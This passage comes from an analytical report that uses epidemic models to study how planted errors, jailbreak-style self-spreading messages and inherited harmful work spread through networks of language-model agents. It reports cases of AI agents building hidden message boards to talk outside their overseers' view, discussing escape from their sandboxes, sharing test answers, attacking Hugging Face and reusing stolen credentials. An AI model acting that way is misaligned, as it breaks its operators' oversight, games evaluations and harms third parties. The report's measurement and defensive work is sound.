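In five of the eight rows, sparser networks were easier to overturn. The row for Llama's preferred words showed the opposite order, and the other two showed no clear trend.

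Under simple contagion, fixed contacts slow a failure down or stop it, as found earlier, because an infected agent repeats exposures to contacts that it has already infected. In the naming game, an agent may need to hear the other word several times before it switches, so repeated exposure from the same contact helps the word spread. Suppose 15% of agents are committed and each agent has four fixed contacts. By chance, about 11% of agents have at least two committed contacts, and they hear the other word in about half of their interactions or more for as long as the game lasts. Once they switch, they reinforce the word for their own neighbours. Under mixing, every agent hears the other word in about 15% of its interactions, and if it happens to hear the word unusually often for a while, those interactions soon drop out of its five-interaction memory.

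This explanation is plausible but untested, since Passaro and colleagues used reshuffled links only to study how consensus forms. Their measure of vulnerability, the committed share, also differs from their measure of speed because it depends on whether a population eventually changes its convention, not how quickly, and each run could last up to 100,000 rounds. Lasting local agreement can delay consensus when a population starts without a convention, and still give a committed minority a foothold later.

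So it is no longer safe to treat mixing as the worst case, even among agents with similar numbers of contacts. For Phi-4's preferred words, a convention tested under mixing would seem to withstand a committed minority of about 28%, but 13% would be enough to overturn it among agents with four fixed contacts each.

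## What do experiments on networks of language-model agents show?

Simulations can cover thousands of agents with little computation if a table of probabilities replaces the language model, as in the naming game. Researchers who query a real model for every message usually study teams of three to six agents. These small experiments can show whether an error passes from one agent to the next and which agents pass it on most easily, but they are much less useful for finding a threshold.

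### Fitting an epidemic model to five agents

Xie and colleagues tested whether an epidemic equation could reproduce the spread of a claim through a small team. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t. The agent has the claim in the next round if it already had it and didn't recover, which has probability (1 − δ)s_i, or if it didn't have it and caught it from an agent whose output it reads.

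Suppose agent i reads the output of agent j. The claim crosses that link if j has adopted it, with probability s_j, and if j then convinces i, with probability β. The link therefore fails with probability 1 − βs_j. If links succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms, so

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))]

This is an SIS model in rounds that assumes simple contagion, with β and δ as probabilities per round. While few agents are infected, the term in square brackets is roughly β times the sum of the s_j. A small infection then grows by a factor of (1 − δ) + βλ₁ per round, where λ₁ is the spectral radius, and spreads if βλ₁ is greater than δ.

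To fit the model, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per network. They planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. They searched for the β and δ with which the model best matched the average share of agents infected in each round.

| Network | Transmission per round (β) | Recovery per round (δ) | Infected at the end |
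|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with two-way links to the hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with a chance of links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh, every agent linked to every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves are typically within three to seven percentage points of the observed ones, though adjusting two parameters to match four points per network makes a close fit easier to get.

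The recovery rate δ is close to zero in all four networks. Even at the highest value, 0.025, an infected agent would keep the codeword for 40 rounds on average, eight times the length of the experiment. An agent has little reason to drop a codeword that it can't disprove. Also, once every agent in a trial was infected, Xie and colleagues counted them all as infected for the remaining rounds, so they would not have recorded any later recovery. The experiment therefore shows that the equation can describe growth, but it hardly tests the threshold, because nearly any β is above the threshold when δ is almost zero.

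The one-way chain is an exception. Its spectral radius is zero, so the linear model predicts that the infection will shrink by 0.5% per round, but the codeword reached 92% of agents.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the equation to six other settings, four of which used a filter to screen the agents' messages. All six were above the threshold, including one where only 4% of agents ended up infected. An infection that grows slowly can stay small because the run ends before it spreads further. The runs are also too short to estimate recovery well. For undefended teams built with LangGraph, a software framework for connecting agents, one fit to attack logs gives a δ of zero and another gives 0.08.

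β falls from 0.92 in the chain, where an agent reads one other, to 0.37 in the mesh, where it reads four. It therefore probably measures more than how easily an agent adopts a claim, which should be about the same in every network. An agent in the mesh whose four sources are all infected would adopt the claim with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, compared with 92% for an agent in the chain with one infected source. Perhaps agents give each message less weight when they receive more of them. The fitting method may also contribute, because it gives every agent the same starting probability of infection instead of starting the codeword where it started in the experiment. With either explanation, a β measured on one network may be badly wrong for another.

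### How much does the starting point matter?

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice saying that a data source had moved into the instructions of the first agent to receive work. They tested teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks, and counted an agent as infected if it repeated or relied on the notice without rejecting it. In five frameworks the notice infected every agent, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, it infected 89% of agents on average.

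The shape of the network affected the timing of the spread more than its reach. The notice moved one agent at a time down the chains, jumped to all the workers in the stars once the hub had adopted it, and reached everyone in the meshes within three message steps. Since almost every team ended up fully infected, the final reach is weak evidence of which network is safest.

The starting point made a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues compared planting the error in the coordinator of a star with planting it in one of the workers:

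| Framework | Infection rate, starting at the coordinator | Infection rate, starting at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The starting agent alone is 25% of a team of four, so the rates for workers must either leave out that agent or include runs in which it never used the claim. In either case, the error rarely got past the coordinator.

The fitted model can't explain this result. With a β of 0.67 in both directions and no recovery, a worker would infect the coordinator within five rounds more than 99% of the time, and the coordinator would then infect the other workers. So in these frameworks, claims must pass from coordinator to worker much more easily than from worker to coordinator. This is plausible, since workers follow the coordinator's instructions while the coordinator only considers their reports. In LangGraph, the coordinator also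 activates one worker at a time, which gives an infected worker fewer chances to infect it. An operator modeling such a team would need separate transmission rates for instructions and reports.

An older experiment seems to show that denser networks are more dangerous, but the attacker's position makes the result harder to interpret. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five networks, each with six agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One agent had instructions to argue for wrong answers. In each round, every agent read its neighbours' answers and reasons and then answered again. The study measured how the accuracy of the five honest agents changed over ten rounds, rather than counting infections.

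| Network | Honest agents that read the attacker | Attacker's average share of what they read | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on common sense | Accuracy on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 10% | 93% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 87% → 84% |
| Ring | 2 | 20% | 94% → 78% | 64% → 61% | 87% → 84% |
| Tree | 2 | 17% | 94% → 75% | 63% → 57% | 88% → 83% |
| Star | 5 | 33% | 95% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 87% → 85% |
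| Complete | 5 | 20% | 94% → 80% | 64% → 58% | 87% → 86% |

The accuracies come from Yu and colleagues, and the second and third columns are calculated from the network measures they report. Those measures match an attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. They also imply that the "star", unlike a standard one, links the outer agents in a ring.

Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected networks tend to be safer, and the chain did hold up best on facts and common sense. But the complete network, which has the most links, did best on maths and better than the star on all three tasks. One likely reason is that each honest agent in the complete network reads four honest agents for every attacker, while in the star it reads only two. This fits the idea that agents respond partly to the share of their contacts that hold a view. That share doesn't explain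 everything, since the tree did worse than the ring even though the attacker's share was slightly smaller in the tree.

Yu and colleagues changed the attacker's position along with the links, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. To do that, they would also have had to test a star with the attacker at its edge. Xie and colleagues made that comparison two years later, and their results suggest that a star is dangerous mainly when the error starts at its hub.

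*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, which Men and colleagues first posted in 2024, also studied attacks on line and star networks. *Mind Viruses* places it among studies of attacks that exploit retrieval memory, where software looks up stored text and inserts it into an agent's context. Because the software does part of the copying, such attacks are weaker evidence of whether an agent will itself repeat a claim it has read.

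### Does an error survive the second hop?

An agent with instructions to spread a claim may convince all its contacts without those contacts convincing anyone else. *Mind Viruses* tests for this with six coding agents that share a folder and a list of tasks. One starts with instructions to promote an ideology and can only send messages. It can message all of the other five in the fully connected version, but only one of them in the other version, and that agent can then message the remaining four.

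Each agent gets 30 turns. Before the end, the software warns the initially clean agents that it is about to wipe their context and gives them one more turn to save what matters to them. A language model then scores each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counts as infected only if its file scores 3, which means the file clearly advocates the ideology.

Messages that spread well in the fully connected team usually failed to spread when they had to pass through the intermediary, although the intermediary convinced other agents in some trials.

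The way the researchers developed the messages may have contributed to this apparent network effect. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the starting instructions and kept the versions that spread best. They scored these versions on the fully connected network, where a message can do well even if only the first agent ever spreads it, so the process didn't require later agents to pass the message on.

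The other experiment in *Mind Viruses* did require this. Two agents meet, exchange messages for up to ten turns each, and then lose their context but keep their files. These include SOUL.md, which the software loads into the agent's main instructions whenever it starts. Agents that caught the infection then meet new, uninfected agents, and the process repeats along the chain. The researchers developed their messages on chains of two hops and tested them on longer ones.

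Some of these messages kept spreading for as long as the researchers followed them, up to ten hops. They included ideologies and also instructions to act, such as creating a file with an advertisement, deleting a user's files or running a script from an unknown source. For the instructions to act, the success of an attempt depended on where the infected agent had stored the message:

| Agent trying to spread the message | Success per meeting | Failed because it didn't try properly | Failed because the other agent didn't comply |
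|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, message in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, message only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the infected later agents had the message in SOUL.md. Averaged over those with and without the message in that file, infected later agents passed it on in roughly 50% of meetings, compared with 61% for the first agent. An infection could therefore grow if each infected agent met more than two clean ones. An estimate based on the first agent alone would overstate the later rate by about a fifth.

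The table also shows that an adopted error can die out without any agent rejecting it. Agents that had saved the message in an ordinary file often ignored it after their context was gone. *Mind Viruses* also reports that agents with a coding task were more likely to get distracted by leftover project files and forget to pass the message on. Busy agents may therefore spread an infection less than idle ones, even if they adopt it just as often.

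Persistence also depends on what counts as the same infection. When the researchers moved ideologies from the coding experiment to the chains, three of the six versions survived ten hops, but the agents at the far end showed little of the original ideology. Each agent had passed on a message, but had retold it in its own words and mixed it with its default instructions. The spread was ten hops if any self-spreading message counts, but much shorter if only the original ideology counts. Messages that told agents to copy a text word for word avoided most of these changes.

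Spread was harder in a more crowded setting, a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The researchers couldn't produce a message that spread well through posts alone, because unrelated posts diluted it and agents trusted posts less than direct messages. They had some success only when the message got agents to run a script that infected them by overwriting SOUL.md.

They also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts collected up to March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 posts from about 400 authors that tried to spread something in this way. In nearly every case, a few accounts produced most of the related posts, and activity stopped soon after those accounts did. Some agents followed the instruction to repost, but there was no sign that others then copied them. The one possible exception was an invented religion. Posts about it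 continued a little longer after its main promoter slowed down, which human interest may explain. The search relied on keywords and similar wording, so it could have missed messages that changed a lot as they spread.

### Which claims spread, and in which models?

The same network can spread some messages but not others. In the coding experiment of *Mind Viruses*, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up advocacy for whales or for the welfare of AI systems, but not the idea that AI should dominate humans. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash took up all of these ideas. Those running DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model were also susceptible to the idea of AI dominance, while those running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it.

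The models ranked differently on the chains, where the messages asked for an action. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even as the first agent in the chain. A model that rejects an ideology may therefore still pass on a harmful instruction. *Mind Viruses* concludes that capability alone predicts resistance poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had developed the messages mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

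Yu and colleagues had found much stronger resistance to harmful content. When the attacker argued for social stereotypes, the honest agents recognised them as biased at least 99.6% of the time. In another test, five attackers surrounded one honest agent running GPT-3.5-Turbo and produced harmful text in every round. The honest agent's text averaged a toxicity score of 0.10, compared with 0.92 for the attackers. Yu and colleagues attribute this resistance to the individual models' safety training. *Mind Viruses* also finds that harmful content spreads less well than benign content, but shows that this protection can fail. Its harmful messages usually presented the harmful action as useful or necessary, whereas Yu's attackers produced openly harmful text.

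Wording made an even larger difference for false claims. In an attack experiment, Xie and colleagues put one false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it ended up in the team's final product. They ran 60 trials for each combination of framework, task type and wording.

| Framework | Network | Plain claim | Presented as company policy | Presented as a security measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
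| LangChain | chain | 0–3% | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 5–47% | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | mesh | 0–5% | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| LangGraph | star | 0–12% | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | star | 0–3% | 32–52% | 33–47% |

Each range covers three task types. Changing the wording often raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100%, even though the links stayed the same. The two star frameworks also differed sharply, so knowing that a team forms a star isn't enough to predict what will happen. Routing rules, prompts and the way the coordinator combines reports probably matter too.

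How an error enters the team may matter as much as how it is worded. A plain claim in an ordinary message rarely infected the final product, but the outdated notice infected every agent in most of the same frameworks when it was part of one agent's instructions. These experiments also differed in content and in how they measured success, so they don't isolate the effect of how the error enters. They do suggest that planting errors in an agent's instructions is a poor way to estimate how far ordinary mistakes spread.

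A one-paragraph warning in an agent's instructions can also stop some kinds of spread. The warning tested in *Mind Viruses* described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. In the chain tests of the action messages, agents with this warning didn't become infected, and some persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its own files.

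The researchers then tried to develop messages that could get past the warning, testing more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 rounds of rewriting. None spread beyond one hop, and the best made that hop in about 5% of attempts. This is strong evidence that the warning works against the kind of message their method produces, which has to ask openly to be copied. *Mind Viruses* notes that a more sophisticated attack might get around the warning. The warning would probably do much less against an ordinary mistake. The planner's claim about pandas contains no request to pass it on, and it spreads because the other agents need a version number.

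### Do ordinary mistakes grow or fade along a chain?

In all the experiments above, researchers planted an error or an attack. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also tracked mistakes the agents made on their own. They ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

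To measure errors, the researchers split each answer into separate factual claims, compared each claim with a set of verified facts, and combined the result with a language model's judgement. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell by about a third, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Unsupported content therefore tended to fade, which seems to contradict the near-total spread in Xie and colleagues' chains.

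Xie and colleagues test whether one particular error survives, while Jamshidi and colleagues measure the average quality of a whole answer. Average quality can improve while a serious error survives, for example if a later agent removes five minor errors but keeps the one that breaks the product. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents also saw the original question at every step, so each had a new chance to answer correctly. The same correction may be impossible in a pipeline where the coder sees only the planner's instructions.

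The formula can give a score above zero even to a claim that exactly matches a verified fact, so 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of claims were false. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769. The later answers therefore scored as better supported but slightly less accurate. Perhaps later agents removed some correct details along with doubtful ones, but we can't confirm this from the averages.

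A chain of agents can both introduce and remove errors, which matters for epidemic models. A model that follows one planted claim leaves out new mistakes by later agents. Average quality reflects those mistakes but doesn't show how far any one mistake spread.

### Why small teams can't show a sharp threshold

The most consistent finding is that the starting point affects how far an error or a new convention spreads. In Xie and colleagues' star networks, an error spread much further from the hub than from a worker. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, far fewer committed agents could overturn a convention if they occupied the hubs. The evidence on density is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' networks, extra links gave the attacker more direct contacts but also gave honest agents more ways to correct one another, and which effect was stronger depended on the task. Chains protected accuracy fairly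 well in that experiment, but in Xie and colleagues' teams they let a planted notice through almost every time. A sparse network can slow an error but contains it only if some transmissions fail.

These results don't identify a threshold. In a small team, the first infected agent is a noticeable share of the total, so the average share of agents infected rises gradually with R instead of staying near zero until R exceeds one. The table compares a fully connected team of five with a very large mixed population. It assumes that an infected agent has one independent chance to infect each contact, and it includes outbreaks that die out early.

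| Average infections caused by the first agent | Average reach, team of five | Average reach, very large population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | about 0% |
| 1.0 | 54% | about 0% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 34% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 64% |

The column for five agents does not show the change at one. A researcher who saw a third of the team infected might conclude that the failure could spread widely, but the same transmissibility would produce only tiny outbreaks in a much larger network where each agent still had four contacts.

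A hundred agents would be better but still too few to show a sharp boundary. In the earlier example of a random network with an R of 0.86, which is below the threshold, a few outbreaks reach dozens of agents. Just above the threshold, when T is 0.35, large outbreaks infect only about 18% of agents. In a system of 100, a few runs may not be enough to tell these two kinds of outbreak apart.

Running few trials adds to the uncertainty. If half of all outbreaks take off, an estimate of that proportion from 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Short runs are another problem, because after five rounds a slowly growing failure can look like one that is dying out.

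A convincing test would run the same agents on the same kind of network at several sizes, and vary transmissibility from well below the predicted threshold to well above it. If the threshold is real, reach should rise more steeply with transmissibility in larger networks. None of the team experiments described here varied both size and transmissibility in this way.

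## Who is really in contact with whom in a deployed system?

In the experiments described so far, researchers set up the network and knew every link. Operators of deployed systems usually know only the links they designed. Their agents may also be able to read and write to a shared memory, a file store or a public website, any of which can connect agents that the design keeps apart.

### Every reader is a contact of every writer

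Suppose 100 agents work in pairs. Each has one contact by design, so a failure that starts in one agent can spread only to its partner. If all 100 can also read and write the same notes file, each has 99 contacts, the number of links rises from 50 to 4,950, and a failure can spread to every agent. To find an agent's real degree, an operator has to list every channel the agent can write to and count the other agents that read at least one of them.

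In a marketplace for agent skills, links run mostly one way, from a few publishers to the many agents that read their skills. A publisher can therefore be a hub with thousands of contacts, while most readers can't infect anyone through the marketplace.

A shared channel can also prolong transmission, because a note stays readable after its writer has corrected itself or stopped running. Suppose a false note stays up for 24 hours, ten new agents read it each hour, and 5% of them act on it. The note then infects 12 agents, even if its writer ran for only ten minutes. Wu and colleagues point out that persistent files can also connect agents that never run at the same time.

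The shape of the growth curve changes too. Direct infection starts with exponential growth, but when everyone reads the same board, the first post may already expose every reader, and later posts add less. If each reader has a constant chance h per hour of finding the post and adopting it, the share infected after t hours is

1 − e^(−ht)

This curve is steepest at the start. It has no threshold, because any h above zero will eventually infect every reader if the post stays up. Epidemiologists call this a common-source outbreak, and the classic example is a contaminated well. Real boards probably fall in between, since a busy board is easier to notice than a single post.

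### Agents with no designed contacts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and closed environment, so by design no agent had contact with any other (each had a degree of zero).

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board, inside a service that agents used to download software packages. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test scored their work.

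Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack. The other 500 probably stayed out more because of timing than because they resisted, since some weren't on the board at the right time. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly, so this group accounts for at least 480 of the 700 attackers.

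Participation also rose quickly. Early on July 11, one agent found a method that worked against Hugging Face, and another reproduced it and posted it on the board. About 20% of the board's agents were taking part at that point, and nearly all were by the afternoon.

All the agents on the board could read the same messages, but some had far more influence than others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but because so many other agents had also stopped, the drop doesn't show how much the attack depended on its coordinators.

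This evidence has two important limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the data include almost no comparison group of agents that had similar tasks but never found the board.

### How did the agents find the board?

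The transcripts show part of how the discovery happened. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible as set, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to score. While exploring the package service, they noticed traces of other agents. One left a request for help, and others exploring the same service found it. After three hours 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. This slowdown fits a common source better than exponential growth. The evidence is weak, though, because the number of agents running also changed, and later batches brought in many more.

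In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI reports that board use was closely tied to task difficulty. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

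Agents created new message boards after OpenAI erased an earlier one. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the package service since May. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which deleted all the messages. New test runs began on the evening of July 7, and by the following afternoon agents had created another board. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board started the one that became the main channel. Neither new board could have depended on the deleted messages.

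Training is a likely explanation. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels and that training had reinforced the habit. The internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents had trained while an unintended board was available. If OpenAI is right, the agents already shared a tendency to look for such channels before they read any messages.

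With so many agents, even a weak tendency in each one could have a large effect. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would start one.

How much each cause contributed is still uncertain. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and neither organisation has published the discovery rate among all agents that could reach the service. Wu and colleagues say an additional, unrecognised channel may also have carried the board's location, but they don't claim to have shown that one existed. METR found that agents used channels besides the main board, passing files through outside services and other parts of the package service, although these probably carried only a small share of the messages.

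### Message boards on the public web

A separate group of OpenAI agents used DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages in six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves. Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. The number of names is only a rough guide to the number of agents, because an agent can use several names and two agents can choose the same one.

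According to Willison's timeline, the first posts appeared on May 24. A moderator cleared them from the board on June 2, but as with the package service, this didn't end the behaviour. Two weeks later, activity rose to about 13,000 edits in a week. When the agents noticed that someone was deleting pages, they began making backup copies. Activity fell to zero by June 22, presumably because OpenAI stopped the runs, but there was a final burst on July 1 and 2.

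Much less is known about how these agents found the site. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and told Reuters that it wasn't related to the Hugging Face attack (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). It hasn't publicly explained how or why its agents used outside sites. The researchers who discovered the activity think OpenAI had given the agents demanding research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). No one outside the company can check this guess without the agents' instructions and transcripts.

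The number of sites is also uncertain. All the investigators who spoke to Satter and Seetharaman had found more than ten further sites; one counted 18 and another group 23. Many of the investigators looked for text identical to that on the German wiki, or for similar usernames. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most finds by one volunteer group were small, much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and most of the new sites hadn't been traced to any company. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried a variety of venues. A contact network reconstructed from such finds leaves out any channel that nobody has noticed yet.

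### Hidden channels and inherited work

Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested two conditions for this kind of spread separately. First, they looked for channels between runs that operators treat as independent. They used public code and documentation to examine 14 ways of deploying agents for testing, and ran five practical checks.

In one coding-agent tool's default configuration, one run could read a newly generated marker from another, even though each ran in its own container. In another system, two attempts at the same task shared a scoring folder, and one could overwrite the other's results. Other configurations blocked such transfers. The researchers used no language model and told the receiving side where to look. Their tests therefore showed that a channel existed, but not that an agent would find or use it.

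Next, they tested whether an agent would continue harmful work that another had started. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release against policy, and used a model with weakened safeguards to produce the unsafe work. Each recorded history stopped just before the harmful action. The tested agent received it as its own preceding work, with the instruction "Continue". For comparison, the same agent also received a normal task and a direct request for the same harmful action. These were the shares of scenarios in which it carried out that action:

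| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts a harmful action may therefore continue one fairly often. Every model except Qwen, which complied with most direct requests, was much more likely to take the action when it inherited the work than when it was asked directly. But each percentage comes from only 20 runs, so a model that took no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

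The final step of the history mattered most. With the history cut short, DeepSeek carried out no harmful actions, even when about three quarters of the text remained. GLM-5.3 Flash carried out harmful actions in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history ended with a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it broke off during reasoning or ordinary text. Complete commands may therefore spread more easily than unfinished plans. But the type of ending wasn't assigned at random, so other differences between the histories could have contributed.

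These percentages are adoption probabilities, not reproduction numbers. In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model, R is the adoption probability multiplied by the number of sessions that receive an infected session's work. With an adoption probability of 40%, R exceeds one if each infected session passes its work to more than 2.5 others on average, and with 95%, just over one is enough. This assumes that agents that adopt the harmful work also pass it on. The researchers didn't test that assumption or observe a self-sustaining outbreak. They also presented the harmful work as the agent's own history, which may be more persuasive than a stranger's post on a board, so adoption could be less common in shared channels.

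### When partners change

A contact network can also be wrong because it treats temporary contacts as permanent. On a random network, R is T(k − 1) when partners are fixed and approaches the mixing value, βk/γ, when they change very rapidly. Most real systems are probably somewhere between the two.

To see what happens in between, give each agent k places for contacts, and suppose that the contact in each place is replaced by a randomly chosen agent at rate σ. Let q be the probability that a given contact is replaced before the infected agent recovers:

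q = σ/(σ + γ)

Early in an outbreak, replacements are almost always susceptible. Let a be the average number of infections caused through a place that holds a susceptible contact. The failure crosses that link before the infected agent recovers with probability T, even if one susceptible contact replaces another in the meantime. The place is then useless until a new contact arrives, which happens in time with probability q, and then the process starts again. Therefore

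a = T(1 + qa), or a = T/(1 − qT)

A newly infected agent has k − 1 such places. The remaining place holds the agent that infected it, and becomes useful only if that agent is replaced. Adding these together gives

R = T(k − 1 + q)/(1 − qT)

When q is zero, this is T(k − 1). When q approaches one, it becomes kT/(1 − T), which equals βk/γ. With the rates used earlier (k = 4, β = 0.04 and γ = 0.1 per hour), the formula gives:

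| Average length of a contact | Different partners met while infectious | R |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4 | 0.86 |
| 100 hours | 4.4 | 0.91 |
| 30 hours | 5.3 | 1.00 |
| 10 hours | 8 | 1.17 |
| 1 hour | 44 | 1.51 |
| Almost zero | no limit | 1.60 |

Contacts that last 30 hours turn over fast enough to bring R up to one, even though an infected agent stays infectious for only ten hours on average. This turnover also removes the limit of k − 1.

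Drawing every contact in a log as a permanent link creates the opposite error. In the row for one-hour contacts, an infected agent meets 44 partners on average. Treating all of them as permanent contacts with the same transmission rate gives an R of 43 × 2/7, or about 12, instead of 1.5. A useful map therefore has to record how long each contact lasts.

Turnover may be especially high when agents from different organisations interact. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect organisations' agents to interact increasingly with outside agents, some unknown. No single organisation governs all the agents on the open internet, so an operator may see its own agents' contacts but not which agents those contacts interact with next.

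### Contagion or a common cause?

Agents that share a model, a prompt or a source document can all fail in the same way without passing anything on. Suppose each of 1,000 agents independently has a 5% chance of making a mistake, so about 50 make it. If each agent had four contacts, an analyst who counts a failed agent as infected whenever one of its contacts failed earlier would find about five apparent infections. If all 1,000 agents posted on and read the same board, the analyst would find about 49, because every failed agent except the first would have a contact that failed earlier.

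We also can't tell from the number of failures whether they spread between agents or had a shared cause. If a bad prompt makes either all the agents in a run fail or none of them, the results can look just like an infection that sometimes takes off and sometimes dies out.

When the network is known, the timing of failures can help distinguish contagion from a common cause. An infection takes time to cross each link, so agents two links from the first case should tend to fail later than its direct contacts. A common cause gives no reason to expect this order. To test for it, an analyst can measure how strongly failure time increases with distance, then shuffle the times among the failed agents and see how often chance produces a pattern at least as strong. In the seven-agent pandas example, two of the later infections were one link from the planner and two were two links away. Chance alone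 would put both nearer agents first one time in six. The probability of getting this order by chance in all three of three independent runs would be 1 in 216.

But that team is a pipeline, so the release agent works after the coder whether or not an error spreads. The timing test is useful only if agents at different distances could fail at the same time. It also doesn't work on a shared board, where every reader is one link from every writer. There, the analyst can instead compare each agent's behaviour before and after it first reads the relevant post.

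Even then, agents in contact may be unusually similar to each other. On the Hugging Face board, some agents with identical tasks formed teams. They would probably have failed in similar ways without talking, so a correlation between teammates' failures would overstate contagion.

Distinctive content can show that agents passed something on. One agent found access credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the board, and OpenAI traced other agents' reuse of shared credentials. These agents are very unlikely to have all found the same credentials independently. This shows that information spread, but not that the message caused an agent's decision to attack. OpenAI's agents had already tried to use exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, in unrelated runs, so they were already somewhat inclined to do this. Most plausibly, a common cause led many agents to look for a board,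 and contact through the board then drew most of them into the same attack.

Removing links at random is a stronger test. For each run, the operator picks some links by lot and replaces the suspect message on them with a neutral one, leaving the rest of the work unchanged. Because the choice is random, agents with and without the link are equally similar on average. If an agent fails in a share b of runs without the link and a share a with it, the probability that the link infects an agent that wouldn't have failed anyway is

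T = (a − b)/(1 − b)

For example, if the coder chooses the old pandas version in 60% of runs with the planner's claim and 40% without it, T is 0.2/0.6, or one third. With 100 runs of each kind, the difference of 20 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error, but with 20 runs of each kind it is only 1.3 times. If agents fail in every run without the link, T can't be estimated. Sharma and colleagues' GitHub Actions tasks come close to this case.

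A failure that remains after the designed links are removed could still have spread through a channel missing from the map. A third set of runs can check for this by fully isolating each agent, with no shared storage and nothing left over from earlier runs. Suppose the coder fails in 60% of runs with the designed links, 40% without them and 25% in full isolation. The 25% is then the coder's failure rate on its own, and the drop from 40% to 25% suggests a channel that the operator didn't know about.

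## How can the reach of a failure be estimated for a particular system?

If an operator knows which agents are in contact and how often each kind of contact transmits a failure, they can calculate how fast the failure would spread and how many agents it would reach from any starting point. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, but measuring the contacts and transmission rates takes most of the work and introduces most of the error.

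### From one failure to a matrix

1. **Choose one traceable failure.** The pandas claim is a good choice because an agent either builds on version 2 or doesn't. "Harmful behaviour" in general is too vague, since content and wording can change transmission from almost never to almost always.
2. **Map the channels from logs.** Record which agent's output appeared in which other agent's context, by what route, and how long each contact lasted. Add every store that two agents can open, even if they haven't used it yet.
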